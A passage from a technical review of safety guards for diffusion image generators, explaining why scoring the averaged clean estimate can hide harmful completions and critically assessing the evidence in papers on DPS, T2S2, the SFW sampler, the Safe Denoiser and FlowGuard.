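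$$E[X \mid x_t, y] = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha_t x_t}{\sigma_t^2} + \frac{y}{\sigma_y^2}\right)$$

The trick fails even on ordinary tasks, such as filling in the missing half of a photograph, because the merged copy has less noise in one half than in the other and the network has only learned to denoise pictures with uniform noise. DPS does not use the trick in either case.

### Small errors in value, large errors in gradient

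An approximate likelihood can be close to the true one everywhere and still have a useless gradient. Suppose an approximation differs from the true log-likelihood by $0.01 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$. The approximation is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by 100. Chang and colleagues raise this objection to DPS and the Gaussian variants, which differentiate an approximate likelihood and assume that the result approximates the true gradient. Taking the logarithm adds another source of error, because the gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p / p$, so a tiny absolute error can dominate where the likelihood $p$ is tiny.

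For the pixel, we can compare the two gradients exactly. At $\alpha_t^2 = 0.1$, with $x_t = 0$, $y = 1$ and $\sigma_y = 0.1$ as before, the true gradient of the log-likelihood is 0.35 and the DPS gradient is 35. The ratio of the DPS gradient to the true one is the posterior variance divided by $\sigma_y^2$, which is 100 here. A smaller step size could correct for a constant ratio, but this ratio changes during the run. By $\alpha_t^2 = 0.8$, the average variance has dropped to 0.07 and a typical ratio is about 7. This may partly explain why the step size needs so much tuning.

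No step size helps when the true gradient is zero. Suppose a sensor reports only the square of the pixel, as some scientific instruments record a wave's strength but not its sign. Both completions have a square of 1, so the measurement can't distinguish them and the correct guidance is zero. DPS instead squares the average of the completions. At $x_t = 0.3$ the average is 0.105 and its square is 0.011, which produces a gradient of 7.2 that pushes the pixel toward white even though the measurement doesn't favor white.

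Steering away from harm can fail in the same way. In the case where black and white are both harmful, no small push can lower the expected harm, but a smooth plug-in score would still fall as the average moves toward grey. The guidance would therefore pull the run toward states whose average looks harmless, and the final picture would still be harmful. The guidance could succeed only by pushing so hard that the result is no longer a realistic picture.

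A guard that blocks outputs by comparing a score with a threshold needs the score to be accurate. A guard that steers by following the score's gradient can tolerate a constant error in the score, but it needs an accurate gradient, and a bound on the score's error does not limit the gradient's error.

### How close the samples come to the true posterior

A restored photograph can look convincing and still come from the wrong distribution. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems*, note that existing analyses of the DPS likelihood error connect only indirectly to the posterior the sampler produces. They prove that this posterior is stable for linear measurements. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the DPS posteriors for the noiseless measurement $y_*$ and the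 noisy measurement $y$ is at most a constant times $\|y_* - y\|^2$. However, the theorem only compares DPS with itself under two measurements, so a sampler could satisfy it and still be consistently wrong. The bound also grows with the measurement error, and in their experiments DPS recovered images less well as they corrupted more of the measurement with extreme values.

Testing accuracy properly requires a problem whose posterior is known exactly. In *Variance Reduced Diffusion Sampling via Target Score Identity*, Duston and Bui Thanh (2026) built one from a Gaussian-mixture prior and a linear measurement with Gaussian noise, in 3, 6, 12 and 24 dimensions. The posterior is then also a Gaussian mixture, so they could sample from it directly. They measured the distance between generated and exact samples and divided it by the distance between two independent sets of exact samples, so a perfect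 sampler would score about 1.

Their samplers reweight 4,000 reference points from the prior by how well each fits both the noisy state and the measurement, rather than using the DPS shortcut. When the measurement was precise, nearly all the weight fell on a few points, so both versions they compared were far from the exact posterior. A new method of blending two estimators helped at intermediate noise in up to 12 dimensions, but most of its advantage was gone by 24. These results show that sampling with a linear measurement is still hard without the plug-in step, though they don't measure the error of DPS.

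In 2024, Shivam Gupta, Eric Price and colleagues proved that no algorithm can sample accurately from every such posterior in polynomial time, even when sampling without a measurement is fast. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. In a simplified example, the left half of each picture encodes a secret, and the right half encodes the output of a one-way function applied to that secret. These pictures are easy to generate by picking a secret and computing the function. Cropping a picture to its right half is a linear measurement, and filling in the left half from that measurement requires inverting the function.

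The theorem concerns worst cases built from cryptography, and photographs are not like those. It also does not imply that expected harm is intractable to estimate, because rollouts from a noisy state involve no measurement. Estimating a 3 percent probability of harm with a standard error of one percentage point takes 300 rollouts, which is a lot of compute but feasible.

Forcing a run toward an outcome that the model would rarely produce can become intractable. Chang and colleagues measure this difficulty by a condition number, the highest likelihood that any image could have divided by the average likelihood over the prior. It is also the average number of complete images one would have to generate to get one by keeping each with a probability proportional to its likelihood. When the "measurement" is a yes-or-no verdict that the picture is safe, the condition number is one over the probability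 of a safe picture. It is 100 for a prompt that gives safe pictures 1 percent of the time, but 1.03 for one that gives them 97 percent of the time, in which case elaborate guidance has little advantage over generating another picture.

### From measurements to rewards

Reward guidance took over the approximation by way of two replacements, which Jain and colleagues set out. The usual goal is to sample from the model's own distribution, reweighted by $\exp(\lambda r(x))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it counts. To do this exactly, the sampler needs the soft value of each noisy state:

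$$V_t(x_t) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log E\big[\exp(\lambda r(X)) \mid x_t\big]$$

The first replacement drops the logarithm and the exponential, leaving the expected reward $E[r(X) \mid x_t]$. The second replaces that expectation with the reward of the clean estimate, $r(\hat{x}_0)$. DPS is the case $r(x) = \log p(y \mid x)$ with $\lambda = 1$, and it replaces the first expression directly with the last.

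By Jensen's inequality, the expected reward used in the first replacement is never higher than the soft value. When differences in reward are small, it is lower by about $\lambda/2$ times the variance of the reward. The second replacement can make the estimate either too high or too low.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and 3 percent of completions are harmful, with a reward of −10, while the rest have a reward of 0. The exact soft value is −0.03, which is almost exactly the logarithm of the probability of a safe result. The expected reward is −0.3, so the first replacement makes the state look ten times worse. If the averaged picture looks harmless, the second replacement raises the value to 0, which ignores the risk. When the rare outcomes are good, both replacements can make the value too low. If the 3 percent have a reward of +10 instead, the soft value is 6.5, the expected reward is 0.3, and the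 plug-in value may again be 0.

Jain and colleagues find these replacements in gradient guidance, particle methods and most search methods. They conclude from a test on a two-dimensional Gaussian mixture that value estimates at high noise are essentially random even in such a simple setting.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the test supports. The test measured the squared distance between each estimate and the true data point, and even a perfect posterior mean would do badly on this measure at high noise. It would not be random, though, because for a state that is almost pure noise it would always be close to the mean of the whole dataset. If the predictions really were scattered, the likely cause is network error, which the formula for the clean estimate magnifies when it divides by a very small $\alpha_t$. The test therefore probably measures averaging error and network error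 together. Neither is the Jensen gap, which also depends on the reward.

### Predicting the clean image directly

If dividing by $\alpha_t$ is the problem, a network that predicts the clean image should do better than one that predicts the noise. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, make this argument and say that direct prediction removes the estimation error even at high noise. They compare how an error in the network's output carries over to the clean estimate, on the straight-line schedule with $\alpha_t = 1 - t$ and $\sigma_t = t$:

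| The network predicts | Error in the clean estimate | Multiplier at $\alpha_t = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Noise error × $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$ | 9 |
| Velocity | Velocity error × $\sigma_t$ | 0.9 |
| Clean image | Clean-image error, unchanged | 1 |

The multipliers are correct, but they apply to errors measured against the actual noise and the actual image, which even an ideal network cannot determine. An ideal noise predictor's error is $\alpha_t/\sigma_t$ times that of an ideal clean-image predictor, so the multiplier only cancels this factor. With ideal training, all three networks therefore give the posterior mean, as Lee and Lee note in their preliminaries. Predicting the clean image directly reduces the effect of a network's imperfections, but the output is still an average and the Jensen gap is unchanged.

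The practical benefit can still be large. In a controlled test, Lee and Lee trained small networks on points scattered around two crossing lines, varying only what the networks predicted. They embedded the lines in spaces of up to 512 dimensions and steered the samples with DPS. In 512 dimensions, 93.3 percent of the samples from the clean-image predictor ended up close to one of the lines, compared with 21.5 percent for the velocity predictor and 0.5 percent for the noise predictor. So some failures attributed to guidance may come from the network's output format. However, no output format changes the fact that the average of points on two different lines usually lies on neither.

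Lee and Lee's second test steered large image generators toward 143 species of birds. They compared the generators at settings where a separate classifier recognised the intended species in about 26.6 percent of the images. The statistical distance between the generated images and real photographs of the species was 32.9 for the clean-image predictor and 38.1 for the noise predictor, where lower is better. This comparison is weaker because the two generators also differed in size and in whether they worked on pixels or latents. Lee and Lee regard those differences as consequences of the choice of prediction target. As evidence, they report that a velocity predictor working on pixels began to produce less realistic birds under strong guidance, while the clean-image predictor kept improving.

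The bird test also shows a problem with using a classifier to evaluate guidance. The classifier labeled some guided images as the target species because of patterns that did not resemble it, and Lee and Lee found that 15 of 17 recent papers on this kind of guidance used measures that would count such images as successes. A guard that steers by the gradient of a harm classifier could lower the harm score in the same way, by adding patterns that the classifier scores as safe, and testing the guard with the same classifier would not reveal the failure.

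### Averaged words

The same substitution is possible in diffusion models for text. Many of them start from a passage of blanks and predict, for every blank, a probability for each word in the vocabulary. A reward model normally takes words as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent them. To score an unfinished passage, a guide can give the reward model the average of the embeddings at each blank, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The same mathematics applies, which is enough to show that this can fail.

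If the score is linear in these probabilities, scoring the average introduces no error. For example, the expected number of banned words in a passage is exactly the sum of their probabilities over all the blanks. But harm in text usually depends on how words combine, and separate probabilities for each blank do not show which words occur together.

Suppose a model is completing the cleaning tip "mix ___ with ___". In one state, it is equally likely to write "bleach with vinegar", which gives off chlorine gas, or "soap with water". In another, it is equally likely to write "bleach with water" or "soap with vinegar", which are both far less dangerous. In both states, the first blank is equally likely to be bleach or soap, and the second is equally likely to be vinegar or water. The averaged embeddings are therefore identical, so any reward model that takes them as input must give both states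 the same score, even though the model writes the dangerous tip half the time in the first state and never in the second.

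## Image guards that score the estimated clean image

Several image guards score the estimated clean image and change the rest of the run if the score passes a threshold. If this averaged estimate looks harmless, the guard does nothing at that step. The three guards below differ in how they score the estimate and how they intervene. A fourth method, the Safe Denoiser, averages in a mathematically justified way, but its practical version reintroduces part of the problem.

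### The SFW sampler

*Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar, 2025) presents a guard whose standard of harm comes from outside the image generator ("SFW" means safe for work). The guard uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP is trained on captioned images so that a picture and a fitting phrase have similar embeddings. The operator names a concept, such as "nudity", and a picture's harm score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the phrase's embedding.

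At each step, the sampler decodes the clean estimate, scores it, and treats the result as the harm probability of the finished picture:

$$p_h(x_0 \mid x_t) \approx p_h(\hat{x}_0)$$

This is the plug-in score. The sampler then adjusts the clean estimate, but only if the score reaches a threshold $\eta$:

$$\tilde{x}_0 = \begin{cases} \hat{x}_0 - \gamma \nabla \log p_h(\hat{x}_0) & \text{if } p_h(\hat{x}_0) \ge \eta \\ \hat{x}_0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

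The next denoising step moves toward $\tilde{x}_0$. In the experiments, $\eta$ was 0.23 and the strength $\gamma$ was 75. The sampler takes the gradient with respect to the clean estimate, so unlike DPS, it avoids compute-heavy backpropagation through the denoising network.

Carvajal Reyes and colleagues added the threshold because they expect the score to be unreliable on images unlike the classifier's training images, and they didn't want a noisy score to disturb harmless runs. This is reasonable for protecting image quality, but a blurred average is itself an unusual image, so a low score early in the run may only mean that CLIP can't recognise its content. The guard then responds as it would to a safe image.

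A second problem, which would remain even if the Jensen gap were zero, is that cosine similarity isn't a probability. Suppose violent completions score 0.30 and peaceful ones 0.15, and 40 percent of the completions are violent. The expected similarity is then 0.21, which is below the threshold, so the guard wouldn't act on a state with a 40 percent chance of violence. With these scores, the chance of violence would have to exceed 53 percent for the guard to act.

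The SFW sampler's score also differs from the expected similarity, because the generator averages latents before CLIP embeds the result. Averaging the normalised embeddings of all the completions instead would give the expected similarity exactly, since cosine similarity is linear in the normalised embedding.

The guard still reduced harm on prompts from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. NudeNet found nudity in 15.9 percent of the pictures from plain Stable Diffusion and in 5.3 percent of those made with the best variant of the guard, which checks for four concepts and acts on the strongest. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues describe this as the lowest rate of all the models they tested, but their table gives 4.0 percent for ESD, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to forget a concept.

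The results for other kinds of harm were weaker. Q16, a general classifier for inappropriate images, flagged 30.8 percent of the unguarded images and 26.6 percent of those made with the best variant on this measure. Another variant used the concept list from Stable Diffusion's own filter, which covers only sexual content. It cut nudity by more than half, but Q16 flagged 35.9 percent of its images. The researchers suggest that this variant may have produced lower-quality images that look disturbing. On harmless captions, the guard hardly changed the aesthetic score or the match with the prompt, as expected, since it rarely intervenes there.

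### T2S2 and its ten-step window

Sakurai and colleagues call their guard T2S2, short for Test-Time Scaling for Safety. It also compares the decoded clean estimate with prohibited concepts in CLIP, with a threshold of 0.19. For nudity, the list of concepts contains only the word "nudity". The main difference from the SFW sampler is that T2S2 goes back to the start when it finds something:

1. It runs the sampler from the initial noise for up to ten steps and scores the clean estimate at each one.
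2. If a score passes the threshold, it stops there and adjusts the prompt's embedding by gradient descent until the estimate at that step falls below the threshold or a limit on the number of updates runs out.
3. It restarts from the same noise with the new embedding and searches again.

The stronger of the two main settings, "High", allows five rounds of up to five updates each. The adjustment is restricted to a matrix of rank 32, which in the paper's tests suppressed nudity with less damage to image quality than an unrestricted adjustment.

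The next table shows how often NudeNet detected nudity with and without the guard. P4D is a set of prompts that attackers optimised to make image generators produce prohibited content. The I2P prompts were not optimised this way.

| Generator | Prompts | No guard | T2S2, High | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | I2P | 9.7% | 3.2% | 67% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | P4D | 72.8% | 5.4% | 93% |
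| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | I2P | 5.9% | 2.6% | 56% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | P4D | 44.8% | 6.1% | 86% |

T2S2 reduced image quality only slightly. Quality is usually measured by FID, a statistical distance between two sets of images, where lower is better. On ordinary captions with Stable Diffusion 1.4, T2S2 had an FID of 12.9, compared with 42.8 for SAFREE, a guard that edits the prompt's embedding without looking at any image. With T2S2, the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, fell only from 25.9 to 25.3. Prohibiting more concepts reduced quality further, and T2S2's FID rose to 27.2 when nudity, two cartoon characters and Picasso's style were all prohibited at once.

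In both generators, the guard removed a larger share of the nudity on P4D than on I2P. Averaging could explain this. If nearly every completion of an attack prompt is a nude figure, the average will probably look like one too, but if only one completion in ten is, the average is mostly clothed. The labels could also explain it. The NudeNet labels in this test include exposed feet, bellies and armpits, so some of the remaining detections on I2P may be bare feet, which CLIP would be unlikely to match with "nudity". The published rates don't show how much each explanation contributes.

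T2S2 checks only the first 10 of the sampler's 28 steps. If it finds no violation, the search ends and the remaining 18 steps, 64 percent of the run, go unchecked. The published algorithm also has a smaller gap. If the guard finds a violation in its last permitted round, it adjusts the embedding and returns it without running the search again.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4's standard noise schedule, the ten-step window covers values of $\alpha_t^2$ from about 0.01 to 0.13. That may be enough for the broad content of a scene, which Biroli and colleagues estimate becomes fixed at about 0.017 for photographs, but it is early for small details. The check on the pixel with two harmful values was still wrong about most states at 0.1, and in Sammani and colleagues' tests accessories usually became fixed last. T2S2's tests cover nudity, cartoon characters and artistic styles, which all tend to fill much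 of the picture, but not violence that depends on an object in someone's hand.

Sakurai and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that early estimates may not contain enough evidence for a reliable decision, and that the guard missed some prompts because the unsafe content became detectable only at later steps. They show examples of failures but don't count them, and they say further analysis is needed to separate the effect of detection timing from other causes.

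The short window is a little surprising because T2S2 restarts from the beginning and could still act on a weapon detected at step 25. A guard that can only steer the remaining steps would gain little from detecting one that late. A longer search would take more compute, because each round would cover more steps before the restart. On attack prompts, the guard's median time per image already ranged from 1.9 to 7.1 seconds, depending on the number of rounds and updates allowed.

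### A probe trained on scores of clean estimates

Han and Lee's harm score weights NudeNet at 40 percent and OpenAI's moderation service at 60 percent. Their appendix gives the moderation endpoint as "text-moderation-latest", OpenAI's name for a text-only model, so it is unclear how it scored images. Decoding the estimate and calling an outside service at every check was too slow for training the control network by reinforcement learning, so they trained a probe, a small network with about 400,000 parameters, to predict the combined score directly from the clean latent and the time step.

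The training data came from 5,000 unguarded runs. The label for each clean estimate was the score that the two detectors, the "teacher", gave that estimate. The probe therefore learns the plug-in score, and a perfect probe would reproduce every error that averaging causes. Labels from the finished pictures would have pushed the probe toward expected harm, just as squared error pushes the denoiser toward the posterior mean.

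The probe's main result is an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The positives here are clean estimates that the teacher scored above 0.5, so the AUROC measures how well the probe agrees with its teacher about the estimates, not how often either was right about the finished picture. The same applies to the false negative rate of 4 percent. If a run ended in a violent image but the teacher scored its blurred estimate as harmless, this test would count the probe as correct for passing it.

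The probe remains a fairly good copy of the teacher. Its AUROC was 0.94 on runs that the control network had altered, which were unlike the probe's training data. It fell to 0.83 under the strongest attack that Han and Lee tried, an optimised change to the latent that took both the probe and the control network into account. Among the limitations, they note that the probe inherits the detectors' blind spots, but they don't mention the details that may be missing from the averaged pictures the detectors judged.

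To show that the estimates resemble the finished images, they compared the CLIP embeddings of the two. On all three generators they tested, the cosine similarity rose steadily, passing 0.90 by $t = 15$ and 0.95 by $t = 10$. Since $t$ counts down from 50, 70 percent of the run is over at $t = 15$. On the 50-step generators, the guard checks nine times, at $t = 45, 40, \ldots, 5$, so only the last three checks come at or after that point.

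High similarity also doesn't guarantee the same verdict. CLIP could score two pictures of the night protest as nearly identical even if a man holds a knife in one and a rolled-up banner in the other. A more useful test would report how often the verdict on the estimate at each step matched the verdict on the finished image.

The control network's training takes some of this unreliability into account. At each check, the network receives a reward for lowering the probe's score, and the weight on that reward rises from 0.1 early in the run to 1.0 near the end. At the end, it also receives a reward that combines the finished image's aesthetic quality and match with the prompt, and subtracts that image's harm score.

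Some of the best evidence that plug-in scores are useful comes from versions of the control network that Han and Lee trained with one of the two rewards removed. Without the final reward, the network learned safety only from the probe's scores of the estimates, yet it cut the share of unsafe pictures on ordinary I2P prompts to 22 percent, compared with 41 percent for the unguarded Stable Diffusion 1.5. Without the probe's rewards, the share was 31 percent. At least on these prompts, training the network to make the averages look safer also made the finished pictures safer, and it helped more than feedback on the finished picture alone.

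With both rewards, 21 percent of pictures from ordinary prompts were unsafe on the main measure, as were 17 percent from adversarial versions of those prompts, down from 49. Q16, which was not used in training, gave similar results (43 to 20 percent and 51 to 18 percent). The advantage over existing guards was smaller. SAFREE reached 21 and 20 percent on the main measure, and 23 and 22 percent under Q16. On this generator, checking the picture as it formed therefore lowered the unsafe rate by at most four percentage points compared with editing the prompt, and about one picture in five was still unsafe.

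Checking at every step instead of every fifth lowered the share of unsafe pictures from 21 to 17 percent and roughly doubled the running time. Checking every sixth step raised the share to 34 percent. Han and Lee attribute this jump to unsafe content that emerges and spreads between checks. The jump is odd, though, because on a 50-step run, moving from every fifth step to every sixth only reduces the number of checks from nine to eight, while going from 49 checks to nine raised the share by just four percentage points. Perhaps the control network depends on the interval it was trained with. This experiment alone doesn't show that an interval of five is safe and six isn't.

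### What the harm rates leave out

The harm rate of a guarded system depends on whether the guard detects a dangerous run and whether its intervention works. A guard could miss half of the dangerous states and still have a low harm rate because it catches the same runs later. It could also detect every dangerous state but fail to correct the image.

None of the three papers measures how many harmful runs a guard missed because the average looked harmless. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues report only end-to-end harm rates and measures of image quality. Sakurai and colleagues also mention cases in which the evidence appeared late, but they don't count them, and a classifier that struggles with blur could also cause the delay. Han and Lee also report the probe's agreement with its teacher and the CLIP similarities.

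The missing measurement, the guard's miss rate at each step, wouldn't be hard to make. One would run the generator without intervening, record the guard's result for every clean estimate, and compare these results with the result for the finished image. Han and Lee's 5,000 unguarded runs already contain most of the data needed. The miss rate would still combine the Jensen gap with errors in the network's clean estimate.

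The low harm rates are still evidence that the guards work, and they might work better than a single early check. Clean estimates sharpen during the run, and a harmful run escapes detection only if every check misses it, so the miss rate of the series is never higher than that of its best check. In the pixel example, adding a check at $\alpha_t^2 = 0.8$ to one at 0.1 lowers the miss rate from 88 percent to at most 3 percent. The SFW sampler checks at every step, and Han and Lee's guard continues until $t = 5$, so both eventually score an estimate close to the finished picture. T2S2 loses this advantage because it stops after ten steps.

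However, a late detection helps less if the guard can't restart. Han and Lee tested this by starting runs with a safe prompt, then switching to a matching unsafe one and slightly perturbing the latent to make the result worse. When they switched at $t = 25$, the guard lowered the share of unsafe pictures from 72 to 33 percent. When they switched at $t = 15$, the share fell only from 65 to 48 percent. The unsafe content in this test arrived late and wasn't hidden by an average, but a guard that first detects hidden harm at $t = 15$ has the same few steps left to remove it.

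The choice of test prompts may also make these guards look more effective than they are. Prompts written to produce nudity lead to a large share of harmful completions, and the harm usually fills much of the picture, so the average is more likely to show it. Averaging should weaken the guards most when a prompt only occasionally leads to a harmful detail, and measuring that effect would require many runs per prompt.

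### The Safe Denoiser

In *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ask what the clean estimate would be if the generator had learned only from safe images. They call this estimate the safe denoiser, and sampling with it would produce only safe images.

To derive it, divide all possible images into safe and unsafe ones, and write $q$ for the probability that the completion of $x_t$ is unsafe. The ordinary posterior mean is then a weighted average of two others:

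$$E_{\text{data}}[X \mid x_t] = (1 - q)\,E_{\text{safe}}[X \mid x_t] + q\,E_{\text{unsafe}}[X \mid x_t]$$

Solving for the safe part gives their theorem:

$$E_{\text{safe}} = E_{\text{data}} + \beta^*\,(E_{\text{data}} - E_{\text{unsafe}}), \qquad \beta^* = \frac{q}{1 - q}$$

The formula pushes the clean estimate away from the average unsafe image, with a weight $\beta^*$ equal to the odds that the completion is unsafe. For a pixel that is equally likely to be black (−1, safe) or white (+1, unsafe), the odds are 1 and the formula correctly gives black: $0 + 1 \times (0 - 1) = -1$.

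An average is the right quantity here because the sampler needs only the gradient in Tweedie's formula, which the posterior mean determines. The mean doesn't have to look like a real picture, since no classifier judges it. The formula only adds and subtracts averages, so it has no nonlinear score that could create a Jensen gap.

The difficulty is now in computing the weight, which depends on the probability $q$, the expected harm that the other guards replace with a plug-in score. The weight also changes sharply with $q$ when harm is likely. It is 0.03 when $q$ is 3 percent, 1 at 50 percent and 32 at 97 percent. In a two-dimensional demonstration by Kim and colleagues, some samples landed in the unsafe region when the weight was half the correct value. When it was double, the samples also avoided the safe area around that region.

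For a real image generator, computing the exact odds would require comparing the noisy state with every safe training image at every step, and there can be billions of them. The practical method instead uses a few hundred or thousand unsafe reference images. It estimates $E_{\text{unsafe}}$ as a weighted average of these images, with more weight on those that better fit the current state. For the odds, it keeps only the numerator, which measures how well the state fits the unsafe images overall, and replaces the rest with a hand-tuned constant. A state that fits safe and unsafe images equally well can therefore get the same weight as one that fits only unsafe images.

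*Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026), which shows that several methods for pushing samples away from unsafe images are versions of one formula, suggests that the practical weight also contains a plug-in step. It reports that the Safe Denoiser as implemented measures the distance from the unsafe images to the predicted clean image, rather than to the noisy state as in the theorem. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the Safe Denoiser, which makes this account more credible. If it is right, the weight is again the harm score of an average. As with the pixel whose two values are both harmful, completions split between two violent reference images could have an average that resembles neither, so the estimated weight would be small even though the odds of harm are very high. When the method runs together with a text-based guard, it also sets weights below a threshold to zero, so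 it may not correct such a state.

The same paper describes Shielded Diffusion, a 2025 method that pushes the run away from a protected image when the clean estimate comes within a set radius of it. This method also checks the distance to the average, so a run with a 10 percent chance of copying a protected photograph would trigger the push only if the other 90 percent of possible outputs left the average within that radius.

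The Safe Denoiser still works well when added to guards that edit or supplement the prompt. The original experiments used 515 unsafe reference images and counted an attack as successful if NudeNet gave the picture a nudity probability above 0.6. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, which are adversarial but contain no explicit words, attacks on unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded 96 percent of the time. SAFREE reduced this to 60 percent. Adding the Safe Denoiser to SAFREE reduced it to 47 percent and took about 0.02 seconds per image.

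The Safe Denoiser helped much less with a wider range of harms. On CoPro, a dataset that also covers hate, self-harm and violence among other categories, adding it to SAFREE lowered the average probability of an inappropriate image only from 15.3 to 14.4 percent. The probability rose slightly for illegal activity and shocking content. Hundreds of nude images probably have more in common with each other than a few thousand images of assorted harms do, so their average is likely to be a better guide to what the sampler should avoid.

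A test on ImageNet gives the clearest sign of a badly estimated weight. The method completely stopped a generator from producing chihuahuas, but a classifier then recognised the intended class in only 14 percent of the pictures from the other 999 classes, down from 76 percent without the method. The exact weight should hardly have changed these pictures, because a run heading for a teapot has almost no chance of ending as a chihuahua. The hand-tuned constant was presumably far too large for most runs.

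Timing makes the weight still harder to estimate. *Safety-Guided Flow* found that attacks succeeded least often when guidance acted only in the first 20 or 40 percent of the run, even when the total amount of guidance stayed the same. The Safe Denoiser also acts early in text-to-image generation, only on time steps 780 to 1,000 of 1,000. On Stable Diffusion 1.4's standard schedule, $\alpha_t^2$ is below about 0.05 throughout that range, so the method has to estimate the odds of harm from a state that is almost entirely noise.

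## Detectors trained to predict the final verdict

A network can also learn from examples to estimate the probability of harm, which the guards above estimate from an averaged picture or tune by hand. A developer runs the generator many times, saves noisy states along the way, scores the finished outputs, and trains a detector to predict those scores from the saved states. The classifier that produces the scores runs only on finished pictures, so averaging cannot hide harmful content from it. Once trained, the detector produces an estimate in one pass that would otherwise take many rollouts.

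### Why final labels lead to expected harm

Suppose the detector outputs a number $c$ for the noisy state $x_t$, and the training loss is the squared difference between $c$ and the harm score of the finished output. The expected loss splits in the same way as the denoiser's:

$$E\big[(h(X) - c)^2 \mid x_t\big] = \big(c - E[h(X) \mid x_t]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(h(X) \mid x_t\big)$$

The second term does not contain $c$, so the best possible output is the expected harm, $E[h(X) \mid x_t]$. Training a denoiser also produces an average, but of pictures, which a classifier then has to score. The detector instead learns to predict the average of the individual pictures' scores, so there is no Jensen gap.

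Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, has the same target. If a share $p$ of the completions is harmful and the detector outputs $q$, the expected loss is $-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = p$. For the pixel whose two values are both harmful, every label is 1, so the detector learns to output 1 in every state.

The detector's labels matter more here than its input. With ideal training, the clean estimate changes whenever the noisy state changes in a direction in which the completions vary, so at a known time step it contains the same information about the result as the noisy state. A detector that takes clean estimates as input could therefore learn expected harm if its labels came from finished pictures. Han and Lee's probe fails to learn it only because its labels were scores of the estimates.

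The source of the training examples also matters. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, a pixel at $x_t = 0.3$ and $\alpha_t^2 = 0.1$ always ends at +1. A detector trained on that sampler's own runs would learn that +1 is certain, while one trained on finished images with noise added afterwards would learn the posterior probability of +1, which is 55 percent.

### FlowGuard

Yang, Fan and colleagues designed FlowGuard to work on many image generators, whose latents differ in shape and scale. For each generator, a linear map turns the noisy latent itself, rather than the clean estimate, into a rough picture of 128 by 128 pixels. The smallest of these maps has 12 parameters, and 100 pairs of latents and decoded images were enough to fit a usable map. A low-pass filter then removes fine detail to suppress the noise, and an image classifier shared by all the generators outputs the probability that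 the finished picture will be unsafe. The filter also blurs the picture, but it does so by smoothing a single noisy state, not by averaging different completions.

Every saved state from a run gets the label of the finished picture. A vision-language model labelled the training images, and people labelled the test images. Training had four stages. The first used steps 30 to 49 of 50, where the picture is clearest, and the last used steps 20 to 30. The detector's F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe images that it flags). With staged training, F1 rose from 0.75 at the noisiest steps tested to 0.95 near the end. Without it, F1 peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 by step 49.

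The training also penalizes the detector for giving different outputs at different steps of the same run. This conflicts with the target, because the true probability should change as the run goes on. For example, a state with a 30 percent risk may lead to a later state with almost none. The penalty has a weight of only 0.01, so it probably does little damage.

At step 20 of 50, FlowGuard did well on the five generators in its training data, but its results on four others were uneven. For those four, the researchers fitted a new linear map without safety labels and left the classifier unchanged.

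| Generator | In the training data | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt | Yes | 94% | 0.89 |
| FLUX.1 | Yes | 92% | 0.90 |
| FLUX.2 | Yes | 90% | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 89% | 0.88 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 88% | 0.90 |
| Qwen-Image | No | 87% | 0.88 |
| Z-Image | No | 85% | 0.87 |
| SDXL | No | 66% | 0.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 65% | 0.74 |

On SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the detector missed about a third of the unsafe images. Its precision was 83 and 85 percent, about as high as on some of the generators it was trained on, so the lower F1 came mostly from these misses.

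The size of FlowGuard's lead over existing detectors is much less certain, because the published results for those detectors are inconsistent. Falconsai, an off-the-shelf image classifier, has a recall of 100 percent on all nine generators, which would mean that it flagged everything. But 46 percent of the FLUX.2 test images are unsafe, so flagging everything would give an accuracy of 46 percent. The reported accuracy is 55 percent, close to the 54 percent that flagging nothing would give. Either way, Falconsai did not separate safe from unsafe pictures at step 20.

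The other two baselines have similar problems. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, has a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 2 percent on Stable Diffusion 3. Half of those test images are unsafe, so a detector that caught all of them could not have a precision below 50 percent. The PixArt results for LlavaGuard, a safety model, imply that 45 percent of the images are safe, while Qwen3-VL's results on the same images imply that 45 percent are unsafe. The paper's claim to improve F1 by more than 30 percent depends on these baseline results. FlowGuard's own F1 scores match its precision and recall.

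Even correct baseline figures would not show how much the final labels helped, because the baselines had no training on noisy pictures and nobody tested them on clean estimates. A direct test would train the same network twice on the same states, once with scores of the clean estimates as labels and once with verdicts on the finished pictures.

### Labels from prompts and labels from images

Two earlier detectors show how much the source of the labels matters. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced In-Generation Detection (IGD), a small classifier that takes the generator's predicted noise at step 5 of 50 as input. Its accuracy averaged 92.45 percent, with 91 percent on ordinary prompts and 94 percent on a set that included adversarial ones. But at a threshold that caught 95 percent of the ordinary unsafe prompts, it also flagged 26 percent of the harmless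 ones.

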